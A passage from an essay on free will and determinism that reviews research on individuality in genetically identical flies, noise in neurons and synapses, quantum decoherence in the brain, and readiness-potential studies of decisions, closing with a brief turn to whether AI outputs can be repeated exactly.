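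Linneweber and colleagues linked this sort of variation to behaviour. Some cells in a fruit fly's visual system can grow into either of two brain areas, and chance seems to determine which. The number reaching one of these areas, the medulla, ranged from 6 to 23. The difference in wiring between the left and right sides predicted how directly a fly walked towards an object, and each fly's performance was stable over time. When the researchers bred from flies at the extremes, the offspring again covered the full range, so the parents had not passed on their way of walking.

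Fruit flies in a featureless maze also have individual preferences for turning left or right. *Behavior Individuality* (Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz, 2021) explains that two flies that prefer the right have offspring with no average preference for either side. The offspring instead inherit how much individuals in their line tend to differ. This variation could be useful in an unpredictable environment, since some of the offspring are likely to suit whatever conditions arise. In this case, genes influence how much the flies vary but don't determine which way each fly prefers to turn.

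Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, tried to find out why genetically identical flies prefer different odours. They let each fly choose between two unpleasant odours, then held it still and recorded how its neurons responded to a range of odours. Responses in the receptor neurons, which detect odours, did not predict a fly's preference. Responses in the projection neurons, the next cells along the pathway, accounted for about 20% of the variation in preference among 69 flies. The differences therefore seemed to arise at the synapses between the two kinds of cell. In a simulation of 3,062 neurons, random variation at those synapses, but not elsewhere in the circuit, reproduced the observed pattern of responses.

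The flies' recent experience of the odours might have changed their neurons. To check, the researchers gave other flies the same sequences of odours without letting them choose, and could not tell from the neural responses which sequence a fly had received. Even so, 20% leaves most of the variation unexplained. Churgin and colleagues estimate that perfect measurement might raise this to 46%, but their uncertainty range is 6% to 90%. They did not alter the synapses to see whether preferences changed, so the link is still a correlation.

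### How learning drives identical flies apart

Differences can also grow after development ends. *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* (Manna, Brea and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,632 flies from 88 wild-type genotypes, with 64 genetically near-identical flies in each. Each fly walked alone in a small Y-shaped maze with one green arm and two blue ones. Half the flies received a mild shock to the feet in the green arm, and the other half received no shocks. Over 20 minutes, the flies made a total of 497,450 choices between arms.

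On average, the flies that could learn spent 23.3% of their time on green, compared with 29.9% for the others. Among flies that received no shocks, individual scores within a genotype usually followed a bell curve, but among the learners they often did not. Manna and colleagues adjusted for differences in the range of scores and found that the shape of the distribution kept changing as the learners made more choices.

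Part of the explanation was which arm a fly happened to be in when the shocks began. A fly on green felt a shock at once, while a fly on blue felt none until it walked onto green. Among flies that received no shocks, the effect of the starting arm soon faded. Among the learners it persisted, because a fly's first experience affected its next choice, which affected what it experienced after that. The effect was largest in flies that learned well but had initially preferred green.

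The researchers compared learning with other influences by simulating flies and removing one influence at a time. The simulation failed if all flies of a genotype began the task alike, so differences from earlier life were essential. Removing learning worsened the overall fit least, and for some genotypes it seemed to make no difference, although only simulated flies that learned reproduced the unusual distributions. The effect of learning was much smaller than that of genes or previous life, and nobody knows whether it would last beyond 20 minutes, so "fundamental" is a strong word for it. Individual sensitivity to shock may also have contributed in ways the analysis missed. Still, the experiment shows that the same upbringing guarantees little about how animals that learn will behave. A program that predicted a fly's genotype from its behaviour was right only 3.4% of the time, compared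 with 1.1% by chance.

### Why determinism survives

The fly and fish results show that animals with the same genes and the same upbringing can still become different individuals. This is consistent with determinism, since clones also differ in details that nobody measures.

Leao and colleagues go further and call biological processes "not perfectly deterministic". But when biologists call an event random, they usually mean that nothing they can measure predicts it. An embryonic cell may switch off one X chromosome rather than the other because of exactly where its molecules were a moment earlier. Some differences were visible in the maze, where flies that started in different arms had different experiences. A determinist would expect those flies to diverge.

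A small difference can be enough. In the 1990s Molenaar, Boomsma and Dolan, in *A third source of developmental differences*, suggested that development itself could create variation that comes from neither genes nor surroundings, because its steps feed back on one another. Eaves, Kirk and colleagues, in *Some implications of chaos theory for the genetic analysis of human development*, explored the idea by simulating pairs of twins with a simple equation:

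*x*ₙ₊₁ = *k x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x* is a trait, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and *k* is a constant that represents the rules of development. Each value completely determines the next. If *k* is 2, twins who start at 0.300 and 0.301 both end up at 0.5. If *k* is 4, the process is chaotic, and after ten steps one twin is at 0.04 and the other at 0.62. An observer who could measure the trait only to the nearest hundredth would see the twins start out identical and end up very different.

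Eaves and colleagues doubt that much of human development is chaotic in this way. In their simulations, chaos reduced moderate similarity far more than very close similarity. If it were common, identical twins would often be very alike while fraternal twins, who share about half of their variable genes, would hardly resemble each other. Twin studies seldom find this. Personality correlations in identical twins are often between 0.4 and 0.6, and fraternal twins are commonly about half as alike as identical ones. Even if chaos is uncommon, a determinist can still explain why two lives separate, given some unmeasured difference at the start and enough sensitivity to it.

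The experiments do not support determinism either, since the results could look the same if some molecular events were undetermined. Accidents of development also do not answer Robert Sapolsky's argument against free will, because nobody chooses them. An animal's own contribution is more likely to be found in learning, because what a fly does affects what it learns next, but the fly did not choose to be standing on green when the shocks began.

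## Would a brain restarted from the same state do the same thing?

The stricter reading of the replay argument requires restarting a living brain from the same microstate, which researchers cannot do. But they can measure how erratically its smallest parts behave, and they can restart a simulated piece of brain from the same state as often as they like.

### Channels and synapses

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Spikes depend on ion channels, protein pores in the cell's membrane. When enough sodium channels open at once, the inflow of charged atoms opens more, and the cell fires. Each channel switches between open and closed in less than a microsecond. Heat drives the switching, as O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014) explain in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, and the voltage across the membrane affects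 only how likely each switch is. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, calls the switching "purely random". Physiologists who recorded single channels found no regularity in the timing, and attempts to explain it as deterministic chaos failed.

These accidents mostly cancel out where a membrane has many channels. The formula for the spread in van Inwagen's replays applies here too. If each channel is open half the time, the open fraction typically differs from one half by 5 percentage points with 100 channels and by 0.3 points with 30,000, roughly the number of sodium channels at one gap in the insulation of a frog's nerve fibre. In O'Donnell and van Rossum's simulations, small patches of membrane fired spikes without any input, while patches larger than about 400 square micrometres almost never did. Channel noise should therefore matter most in a neuron's thin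 branches, where there are few channels.

Synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next, are much less reliable. When a spike arrives, the first neuron may release a packet of chemical transmitter, which changes the voltage of the second, but often it releases nothing. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the average probability of release at 0.2 to 0.8 for synapses in the central nervous system, and experiments in living animals suggest values towards the low end. The effect of a packet also varies, because packets differ in content and the receptors that detect the transmitter open partly by chance.

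Suppose that spikes reach ten synapses at once, and that each synapse releases transmitter independently with probability 0.5. The probability that exactly *k* of them do so is C(10, *k*)/2¹⁰, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* synapses from ten. To find the probability that two runs produce the same number of releases, we square this for each *k* from 0 to 10 and add up the results:

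Σ [C(10, *k*)/2¹⁰]² = C(20, 10)/2²⁰ = 184,756/1,048,576 ≈ 0.18

So the number of releases matches only about 18% of the time, and all ten synapses do the same thing in both runs only once in 1,024. But the calculation treats the two runs as independent. If the exact arrangement of the molecules determines each release, two perfect replays will match at all ten synapses every time, and the 18% will apply only to runs that start slightly differently.

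Unreliable synapses may be useful. Noise sometimes lets through a signal that would otherwise be too weak to make the next neuron fire. Releasing transmitter also uses energy, and Rusakov and colleagues cite calculations in which each release conveys the most information when the probability of release is between 0.2 and 0.8. Junctions between nerves and muscles have to be reliable, and they have many release sites in parallel, so failures at individual sites matter little.

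### Restarting a simulated piece of cortex

*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such small failures change what a whole network does. The test used a detailed computer model of a piece of rat cortex, the outer layer of the brain, that processes touch, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model includes four kinds of noise: failures to release transmitter, spontaneous releases, random switching of potassium channels in 1,137 of the neurons, and a weak fluctuating current in every cell.

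The researchers ran the model without sensory input, saved its complete state and resumed it twice, with different random numbers for the noise in each run. They did this from 40 saved states and compared each neuron's voltage in the two runs, on a scale from 1 (identical) to 0 (no more alike than in unrelated runs). Measured by correlation, the similarity decayed with a time constant of 11.5 milliseconds. At that rate, 37% is left after 11.5 milliseconds and 14% after 23. The decay was not exactly exponential, and a faint similarity lasted for about 200 milliseconds.

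Release failures at synapses caused most of the separation between runs. When these failures were the only noise, the runs separated almost as quickly as with all four kinds, but with only channel noise or only the fluctuating current, the runs separated much more slowly.

Nolte and colleagues then made the model deterministic. A computer generates "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number called a seed, so a simulation that reuses its seeds repeats exactly. When they added one extra spike in one neuron, the runs still diverged, though less quickly than with the noise on. Even a pulse of current so small that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge. An extra spike might have distorted the test by making a synapse use its random numbers out of turn, so the researchers repeated it with synapses that used no random numbers and got similar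 results. When they disconnected the neurons and played recorded input to each one separately, an extra spike caused only a brief disturbance. The divergence therefore depended on neurons passing the disturbance to one another.

Sensory input made the runs much more alike. The researchers gave the model spikes recorded from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, while rats' whiskers were moving. Over 30 runs with this input, the firing times of some neurons varied by only milliseconds. Yet fibres from the thalamus made up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in one layer of the cortex, and a smaller share in the layers below. Most neurons stopped firing reliably when they received the thalamic input without the rest of the network's response to it. The connections that magnify noise can thus also spread a reliable response. After a restart, the voltages still diverged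 about as quickly as they did without the input, but the shared input limited how different they became.

Whether a replay comes out the same may therefore depend on how closely we compare it with the original. Two replays of a woman hearing her name could differ in thousands of spikes and still both end with her turning her head. Noise is more likely to change the result when she chooses between two options that seem equally good. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) describes a simulated network of 500 neurons that decides between two alternatives. When the evidence for both was equal, the network chose each about half the time. Random differences in firing before the evidence arrived predicted its choice on more than 68% of trials.

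Neither simulation is evidence that brains are indeterministic, because the researchers built in the randomness and used a deterministic rule to generate it. Nolte and colleagues give good reason to think that if a few synapses behave differently in a second run, the detailed activity around them will soon differ too. But their model represents a tiny part of a two-week-old rat's brain, so we cannot learn from it how often such differences would change what an animal does.

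### Noise or missing information

A neuron responds in almost the same way each time an experimenter injects the same current into it. *The Case of the Noisy Neurons* (2004) infers that the noise in neurons' activity comes from the many signals they receive, not from the neurons themselves. But injected current bypasses the synapses, which were the most important source of noise in Nolte and colleagues' model. O'Donnell and van Rossum add that these experiments may understate channel noise, because the neuron's branches are electrically quieter than they would be with natural input.

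Variation can also look random because nobody has measured its cause. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* recommends the term "unexplained variability" for this reason. For example, neurons in the visual cortex can take part in mental imagery when a person's eyes are closed. An experimenter who does not know what the person is imagining will see large changes in activity with no apparent cause.

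Better measurement can make much of the apparent noise disappear. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice feeling their surroundings with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came just after a whisker touched something, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some variation is unavoidable because spikes come in whole numbers. A neuron that averages 1.5 spikes per touch varies least if it fires once on half the touches and twice on the other half, which gives a variance of 0.25. If its spikes came independently at random, the variance would be 1.5.

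Irregular activity can even arise without any source of chance. *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* (Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated network of a few hundred deterministic units whose activity was irregular enough to replace a random number generator. It supplied noise to other networks, including one that generated images of handwritten digits.

Still, measuring more has not removed all the variation. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* added signals of the brain's overall state to a model that predicted how visual neurons respond. The predictions remained far from perfect, and the paper says noise inside cells may be part of the reason. Nolte and colleagues' results suggest that both sides are partly right. Their model generated its own noise, but its spike counts varied less than they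 often do in living animals, so they attribute the rest of the variation to signals from elsewhere in the brain.

Those signals would be the same in two perfect replays, so they could not make the replays differ. Only an event that the complete starting state did not determine could do that.

### How fast a tiny difference grows

Nolte and colleagues call their network chaotic because it magnifies small disturbances. Suppose that two runs of a deterministic brain differ at first by one part in a trillion, and that the difference doubles every 20 milliseconds. This rate is only an illustration. After *t* milliseconds, the difference is

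10⁻¹² × 2^(*t*/20)

Suppose a brain is run twice from starting states that differ in some quantity by one part in a trillion, and that this difference doubles every 0.02 seconds. The difference would become as large as the quantity itself after about 40 doublings, or 0.8 seconds. Making the starting states agree a thousand times more closely would delay this by only ten doublings, or 0.2 seconds. For the two runs to stay close for an hour, the starting states would have to agree to about 54,000 decimal places.

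Real differences do not grow so steadily, and a shared stimulus can keep two runs from moving far apart. Doubling also cannot create a difference between two identical runs. But if some molecular event is undetermined, chaos could give it large effects within about a second.

### From heat to quantum uncertainty

Braun believes that ion channels are random in principle and that this randomness comes from heat, with no need for quantum mechanics. But in classical physics, heat is the motion of molecules, whose collisions follow deterministic laws. As Yurchenko (2022) points out in *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates*, classical thermal noise does not violate determinism. Braun grants that unknown influences are difficult to exclude in most experiments, and thinks recordings of isolated channels come closest to excluding them. Even in those recordings,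 the channel could be responding to the exact positions of water molecules, which nobody can track.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that quantum mechanics is already present in the heat. They treat molecules as colliding billiard balls. In quantum mechanics, a ball cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so there is always some uncertainty, Δ*b*, about where it will strike the next ball. Because the balls are round, each collision magnifies the uncertainty. If *r* is the radius of a ball and *l* is the average distance between collisions, then after *n* collisions the uncertainty is

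Δ*b* × (1 + 2*l*/*r*)ⁿ

Once the uncertainty is as large as *r*, quantum mechanics no longer determines which ball will collide next. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that this takes about 25 collisions for bumper cars and 8 for real billiard balls. For the molecules in air, and in water at body temperature, the uncertainty is that large almost from the start. They conclude that all the randomness in these molecules' movement is quantum.

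Albrecht and Phillips extend the argument to a coin toss. Fluctuations in ion channels can make the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a millisecond, and they calculate that this changes the number of turns the coin makes by about half a turn, enough to swap heads for tails. Their figures favour this conclusion, since they imply a coin one centimetre wide that turns more than 600 times a second. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change the coin's rotation by only about 3% of a turn. They offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument, and their case about water does not depend on it.

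They also claim that every successful use of probability has a quantum origin, and admit that one counterexample would refute this. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event can alter. They reply that the chance lies in the choice of digit, which depends on someone's neurons or a device such as a roulette wheel.

The narrower claim about water is enough to challenge the replay argument. If quantum uncertainty is real indeterminacy, the water around channels and synapses could move differently in a second run. Some synapses would release transmitter when they had not in the first run, and the networks around them would magnify the difference. Each step is plausible, but nobody has traced a quantum event to a decision. A libertarian would still have to explain why a choice that began this way was more than luck.

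### Could the brain be a quantum computer?

People often object that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum effects to matter. This is a good objection to the more ambitious idea that the brain is a quantum computer. A quantum computer works only while its superpositions (combinations of different states) last, and contact with the surroundings quickly destroys them through a process called decoherence.

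The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding involves something no ordinary computer could reproduce. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum computation takes place in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, the proteins enter superpositions that last until a gravitational effect collapses them.

*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) calculates how long superpositions could last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be in a superposition of two places about 10 nanometres apart. A collision between any one of them and a water molecule or another ion would destroy the superposition. This takes about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for a single ion, so it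 takes about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a million. Tegmark's figure for microtubules was 10⁻¹³ seconds. He compared these times with those of brain processes that take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but they rejected Tegmark's figure for microtubules. Tegmark had assumed an electrical disturbance in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, the proteins are in two shapes at once, and their atomic nuclei are displaced by only about the width of a nucleus, roughly ten million times less. With this and other corrections, Hagan and colleagues calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

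That is still too short, since the theory requires superpositions that last from milliseconds to a second. To get times of 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, Hagan and colleagues suggest that ordered water and a gel of protein filaments shield the microtubules. The proposal therefore depends on shielding that their calculation assumes but does not test. They also object that superpositions in Tegmark's formula last longer as the temperature rises, when they should decay faster. *Quantum Models of Mind* replies that this criticism is mistaken about the temperature regime.

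Some quantum theories of the mind do not need long-lasting superpositions. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a response to Tegmark's paper of the same title, defends a theory in which thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects that survive decoherence.

Rapid decoherence does not make the brain deterministic. Tegmark discusses the physicist Henry Stapp's argument that the brain's activity may depend on the positions of a few calcium atoms, which could be in superposition. He imagines someone who counts to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. Decoherence stops the two alternatives from affecting each other, but it doesn't select one of them, and the result seems random to the person. Tegmark concludes that a simulated brain might need some randomness to imitate this, and that an ordinary random number generator would be enough.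 So a brain that can't work as a quantum computer can still do things that nobody could predict from a complete physical description of it.

### Why no brain recording can settle the matter

Physicists agree on how to calculate quantum probabilities but disagree about what lies behind them. Liljenström (2025), in *Can physics and neuroscience allow for free will?*, contrasts the Copenhagen interpretation, which makes nature inherently probabilistic at small scales, with David Bohm's deterministic theory. In Hugh Everett's "many worlds" interpretation, which Tegmark draws on, the basic equation of quantum mechanics always holds and every possible outcome occurs. Collapse theories change that equation so that superpositions end at random. These views explain a single release at a synapse differently:

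| View | Why the synapse released transmitter | What could happen in an exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Nothing settled it beforehand | It might not release any |
| Collapse theories | A random collapse selected this outcome | It might not release any |
| Bohm | The exact positions of the particles settled it | It would release transmitter again |
| Everett | Both outcomes occurred, in separate branches of the world | Both would occur again |

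In Everett's view, the world as a whole is deterministic, so replaying it would produce the same branches. But if quantum events affect a decision, the person smiles in some branches and frowns in others, so the replay doesn't produce a single choice.

Bell's theorem, a result about distant particles, rules out many deterministic theories but not all of them, although people sometimes think it has refuted determinism. Bohm's theory remains possible because it allows distant particles to affect each other instantly. Yurchenko mentions another way out, superdeterminism, in which the past also fixes which measurements experimenters choose to make.

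Recording a brain more precisely could not decide between Copenhagen, Bohm and Everett, because they predict the same statistics for anything an experimenter could measure there. If neurotransmitter releases at a synapse looked perfectly random, a follower of Bohm would say that they depend on particle positions we do not know. To refute this, an experimenter would have to start the synapse twice with all its particles in the same positions and get different results, but Bohm's theory implies that nobody can know or arrange the positions that precisely. And if someone could predict every release, perhaps from local calcium levels, defenders of Copenhagen could reply that quantum mechanics makes some events almost certain.

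Collapse theories are easier to test because they predict slight departures from standard quantum mechanics. When Tegmark wrote, no experiment had given any reason to change the basic equation of quantum mechanics. A brain would be a poor place to look for such departures because ordinary collisions destroy its superpositions almost at once. Physicists would do better to study small, well-isolated objects, and anything they found would apply to brains, which are made of the same kinds of particles.

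Neuroscientists can still investigate how often noise at synapses changes what an animal does. If noise rarely changes the outcome except in close decisions, most choices would come out the same in a replay even if physics is indeterministic. The replay argument could then apply to those choices without assuming strict determinism.

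## What brain activity before a decision shows

Brain recordings cannot settle whether determinism is true, but they can bear on another threat to agency, which is that conscious deliberation may not affect what people do. Suppose a woman spends a minute considering a job offer, but brain processes she is unaware of have already settled that she will accept it. Her deliberation would then make no difference to what she does, whether or not the world is deterministic. Compatibilists have as much reason to worry about this as libertarians, since both think deliberating normally helps bring about what people do.

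### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the start of brain activity before a movement with the moment students noticed wanting to move. Each student watched a spot of light circle a screen every 2.56 seconds, waited for one full turn, and then flexed the fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements. The researchers could not measure it reliably in a single trial, so they averaged the recordings from 40 movements.

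When the students said that all 40 movements were spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported that the wish to move came only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity, roughly 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Libet still thought consciousness had a role, because a person might veto the movement in the remaining time.

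The reported times are not very accurate. When Libet and colleagues asked the students when they had moved, the average answer was 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. In *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) review later versions of the task, in which the average time at which people reported wanting to move ranged from 355 to 74 milliseconds before the movement. They still accept that the readiness potential begins first.

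It is less clear that the readiness potential marks a decision. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made small movements without noticing while they counted backwards in threes. A readiness potential, though a smaller one, preceded those movements too. The participants in Libet's experiment may also have been timing an urge rather than a decision, since people often decide not to act on their urges. *The performance of mind* (2026) adds that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move when they took up the task, which left only the exact moment open. Most were also told to let the urge appear on its own, without planning, so the experiment is a poor test of whether conscious planning affects what people do.

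### Predictions from scans and single neurons

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) tested whether brain activity could predict *which* movement a person would make. Participants lay in a scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A new letter appeared on a screen every half second, and they remembered which one was showing when they decided. A computer program learned to recognise the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses. In the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, these patterns contained information about the choice seven seconds before people reported making it. Because the scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of neurons, the true lead may have been up to ten seconds.

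Nobody misreads a clock by seven seconds, so this result avoids one weakness of Libet's. But the predictions were not much better than guesses. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts their accuracy at 55% to 60%, when guessing would be right half the time. A follow-up with a more powerful scanner, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, reached 57%. A choice between two equally likely buttons carries one bit of information, and a prediction that is right with probability *p* supplies

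1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of it. At 60% accuracy this is about 0.03 bits, which leaves 97% of the uncertainty about the choice.

Even this small advantage may have come from past choices. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) raises this possibility about a later study by Soon's team, which predicted with 60% accuracy whether people would add or subtract two numbers. If someone tends to switch after making the same choice twice, brain activity that reflects the last two choices will help predict the next one. Soon and colleagues say they made sure that no information carried over between trials in the 2008 experiment.

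Electrodes inside the brain gave more accurate results. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings from 1,019 neurons in twelve patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients pressed a key at will while watching a clock like Libet's. Some neurons gradually fired faster before the reported urge to press, and others more slowly. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, a program could detect the approaching decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient was aware of it.

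This figure is not comparable with Soon's 60%. Fried's program had to distinguish activity shortly before the reported urge from activity a second or two earlier, so it detected a change in activity, not which option the patient would choose. (In a smaller test, three patients also chose which hand to use, and the researchers could predict the choice from the neurons' activity well above chance.) The researchers also combined neurons from different patients as if they belonged to one brain. With 37 neurons recorded in a single session, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge. Every stretch of recording they analysed ended in a key press, so we cannot tell from the results how often the same change occurs without a press.

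### How random fluctuations can look like an early decision

That gap matters because of an explanation of the readiness potential that Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed. In their model, a person moves when the activity *x* in some part of the motor system reaches a threshold. Over each short interval Δ*t*, the activity changes by

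Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of the noise. The readiness potential then arises as follows:

1. The push raises the activity and the leak lowers it. Without noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*, a little below the threshold, and the person would never move.
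2. Noise makes *x* wander around that level. Each value builds on the one before, so *x* drifts up and down and does not jump.
3. Sooner or later *x* drifts over the threshold, and the person moves.
4. A researcher lines up many recordings at the moment of movement and averages them backwards in time. Every recording ends at the threshold, so *x* was usually fairly high just before. Further back the recordings have less in common, and their average falls to its usual level.

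The average is a smooth ramp, although nothing in particular happened when it began. If the threshold is *θ*, the average activity *t* seconds before the movement is roughly

*I*/*k* + (*θ* − *I*/*k*)*e*^(−*kt*)

With a leak rate of 0.5 per second, which is typical of these models, average activity has risen 37% of the way from its usual level to the threshold by two seconds before the movement, and 61% of the way by one second before. Similarly, share prices rise on average in the weeks before they first reach $100, though nothing has settled in advance that they will get there.

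On this account, the decision to move happens when the activity crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports Schurger's estimate that this happens about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of the decision. If so, Libet's 350 milliseconds would not be a delay between deciding and becoming aware of the decision.

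Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people at unpredictable moments with a signal to respond at once. If someone's brain activity happened to be high already, it would have less far to rise, and they should respond faster. The fastest responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that began before the signal, even though the person was not preparing to move. A second experiment confirmed this. The build-up could not have been a decision to respond, because nobody knew the signal was coming.

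Researchers still disagree about how much of the activity before a movement is noise. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reports that activity across the cortex predicted, three to five seconds ahead, when mice would pull a lever for water, and that their motor cortex became less active about five seconds before the pull. This looks more organised than random drift. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the 2008 scanning study, and Schurger debated whether decisions come early or late. They did so at the 2023 meeting of the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium, where they planned to develop a joint way of testing the two views.

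Schurger's model removes the evidence for an early unconscious decision, but it does little to show that consciousness controls the movement. If a chance drift in brain activity that the person cannot feel determines when her hand moves, she did not consciously pick that moment. This lack of conscious control matters little when she doesn't care when she moves.

### Choices that matter

People usually want control over decisions that have consequences. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz and colleagues (2019) showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, participants chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, both charities received $500 whichever key participants pressed. A clear readiness potential preceded these arbitrary presses, but the researchers found no reliable one before the choices that affected the donation.

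They explain the difference by extending Schurger's model. When the choice matters, another part of the brain compares the two charities and triggers the movement once that comparison reaches a threshold. The motor area is still noisy, but its noise no longer determines when the hand moves, so averaging the activity before each movement no longer selects the times when that activity happened to be rising.

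Deliberate choices took about 2.3 seconds and arbitrary ones about 1 second, which might have distorted the comparison. But the pattern was the same when the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. The evidence that the readiness potential was absent before deliberate choices is weaker. One statistical test was inconclusive, another gave moderate support, and 5 of the 18 participants showed a significant build-up before these choices.

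The difference did not appear in a larger experiment. At the consortium's 2023 meeting, Guillaume Pech described a study in which 50 people chose between two options, sometimes to increase a payment and sometimes for no gain. The readiness potential was the same in both cases, although people put more effort into the choices that affected their pay and felt that those choices were more voluntary. In a doctoral thesis, Pech (2026) concludes that having reasons can strengthen several markers of voluntary action. It is still uncertain whether the readiness potential disappears when a choice matters, but both experiments suggest that results about pointless button presses should be applied cautiously to decisions that people make for reasons.

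Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, compared free choices with forced ones. Forty-nine adults saw either a two-coloured balloon, from which they picked a colour, or a one-coloured balloon, whose colour they had to accept. They pressed the same key as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards. A signal over the back of the head rose to about the same level before every press, and rose more steeply when people decided quickly. The researchers compare this signal to a loading bar in Scientific American. They found no reliable difference in the signal between free and forced choices just before the press.

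Both tasks involved reaching a decision, since people in the forced trials still had to identify the colour and commit to it. A similar signal could build up from what a person sees or from what she prefers, so finding it in both tasks does not show that the free choices were forced. Many participants' free choices did follow their preferences or a plan, such as collecting a variety of colours. The experiment is better evidence about how decisions end than about what makes people choose one thing over another.

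### Predictable choices and idle reasons

Schurger, Roskies and Maoz (2025) argue in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* that predictions that are 60% accurate may reflect only a leaning towards one option, which the person could still overrule. They think that unless predictions are nearly perfect, we can't tell whether people had already decided without knowing it.

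Imperfect prediction does not show that choices are undetermined either. Soon's scanner took one image every two seconds, and each point in the image combined the activity of a great many neurons. A fully determined choice could easily depend on details that the images miss. The noise in Schurger's model could also be determined rather than real chance.

Even if a future scanner could correctly predict every choice ten seconds ahead, that alone would not show that people's reasons had no effect on their choices, because the scanner might be detecting the effects of those reasons. Maoz and colleagues' experiment illustrates this with predictions based on how participants had rated charities beforehand. When participants strongly preferred one of a pair and their choice determined the donation, they chose the one they had rated higher 99% of the time. When both charities would get the same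 amount, they did so only 54% of the time, even with a strong preference. Participants were most predictable when they had a good reason to choose one charity, because they acted on that reason.

A prediction would be more troubling if it stayed correct whatever the person learned afterward. An experimenter could wait until the scanner had predicted a donation and then tell the donor that the charity was a fraud. If she gave the money anyway, but would have refused had she heard the news earlier, her choice would have stopped responding to reasons before she knew she had made it. The evidence so far suggests that people can change their minds until very late. The summary of Haynes and Schurger's debate mentions experiments with live feedback from brain signals, in which people could cancel a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began.

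If the donor changed her mind, that would show that her reasons made a difference, but not that she had to be conscious of them. The experimenter could test whether she had to be conscious of them by sometimes presenting the news too briefly for her to notice and seeing whether it still affected her choice. Even if it did, she could meet List's conditions for free will, which do not include consciousness. Philosophers who think a person is responsible only for what she consciously decides would need to know whether her awareness of the news made any difference.

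## Can an AI system's behaviour be repeated exactly?

No experimenter can return a donor to the exact state she was in before she chose a charity, but engineers can do something close to this with a computer program. Turing (1950) noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A digital computer is less sensitive because it moves between clearly distinct states, like a switch that is either on or off, and a slight disturbance leaves the switch where it was. Engineers can therefore record a program's whole state as a finite list of digits and restore it exactly. Turing added that the nervous system is not a machine of this kind, since a small error in the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

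Large language models run on digital computers, yet they usually answer differently when asked the same question twice. Much of this variation comes from a step that engineers include on purpose.

### From scores to words

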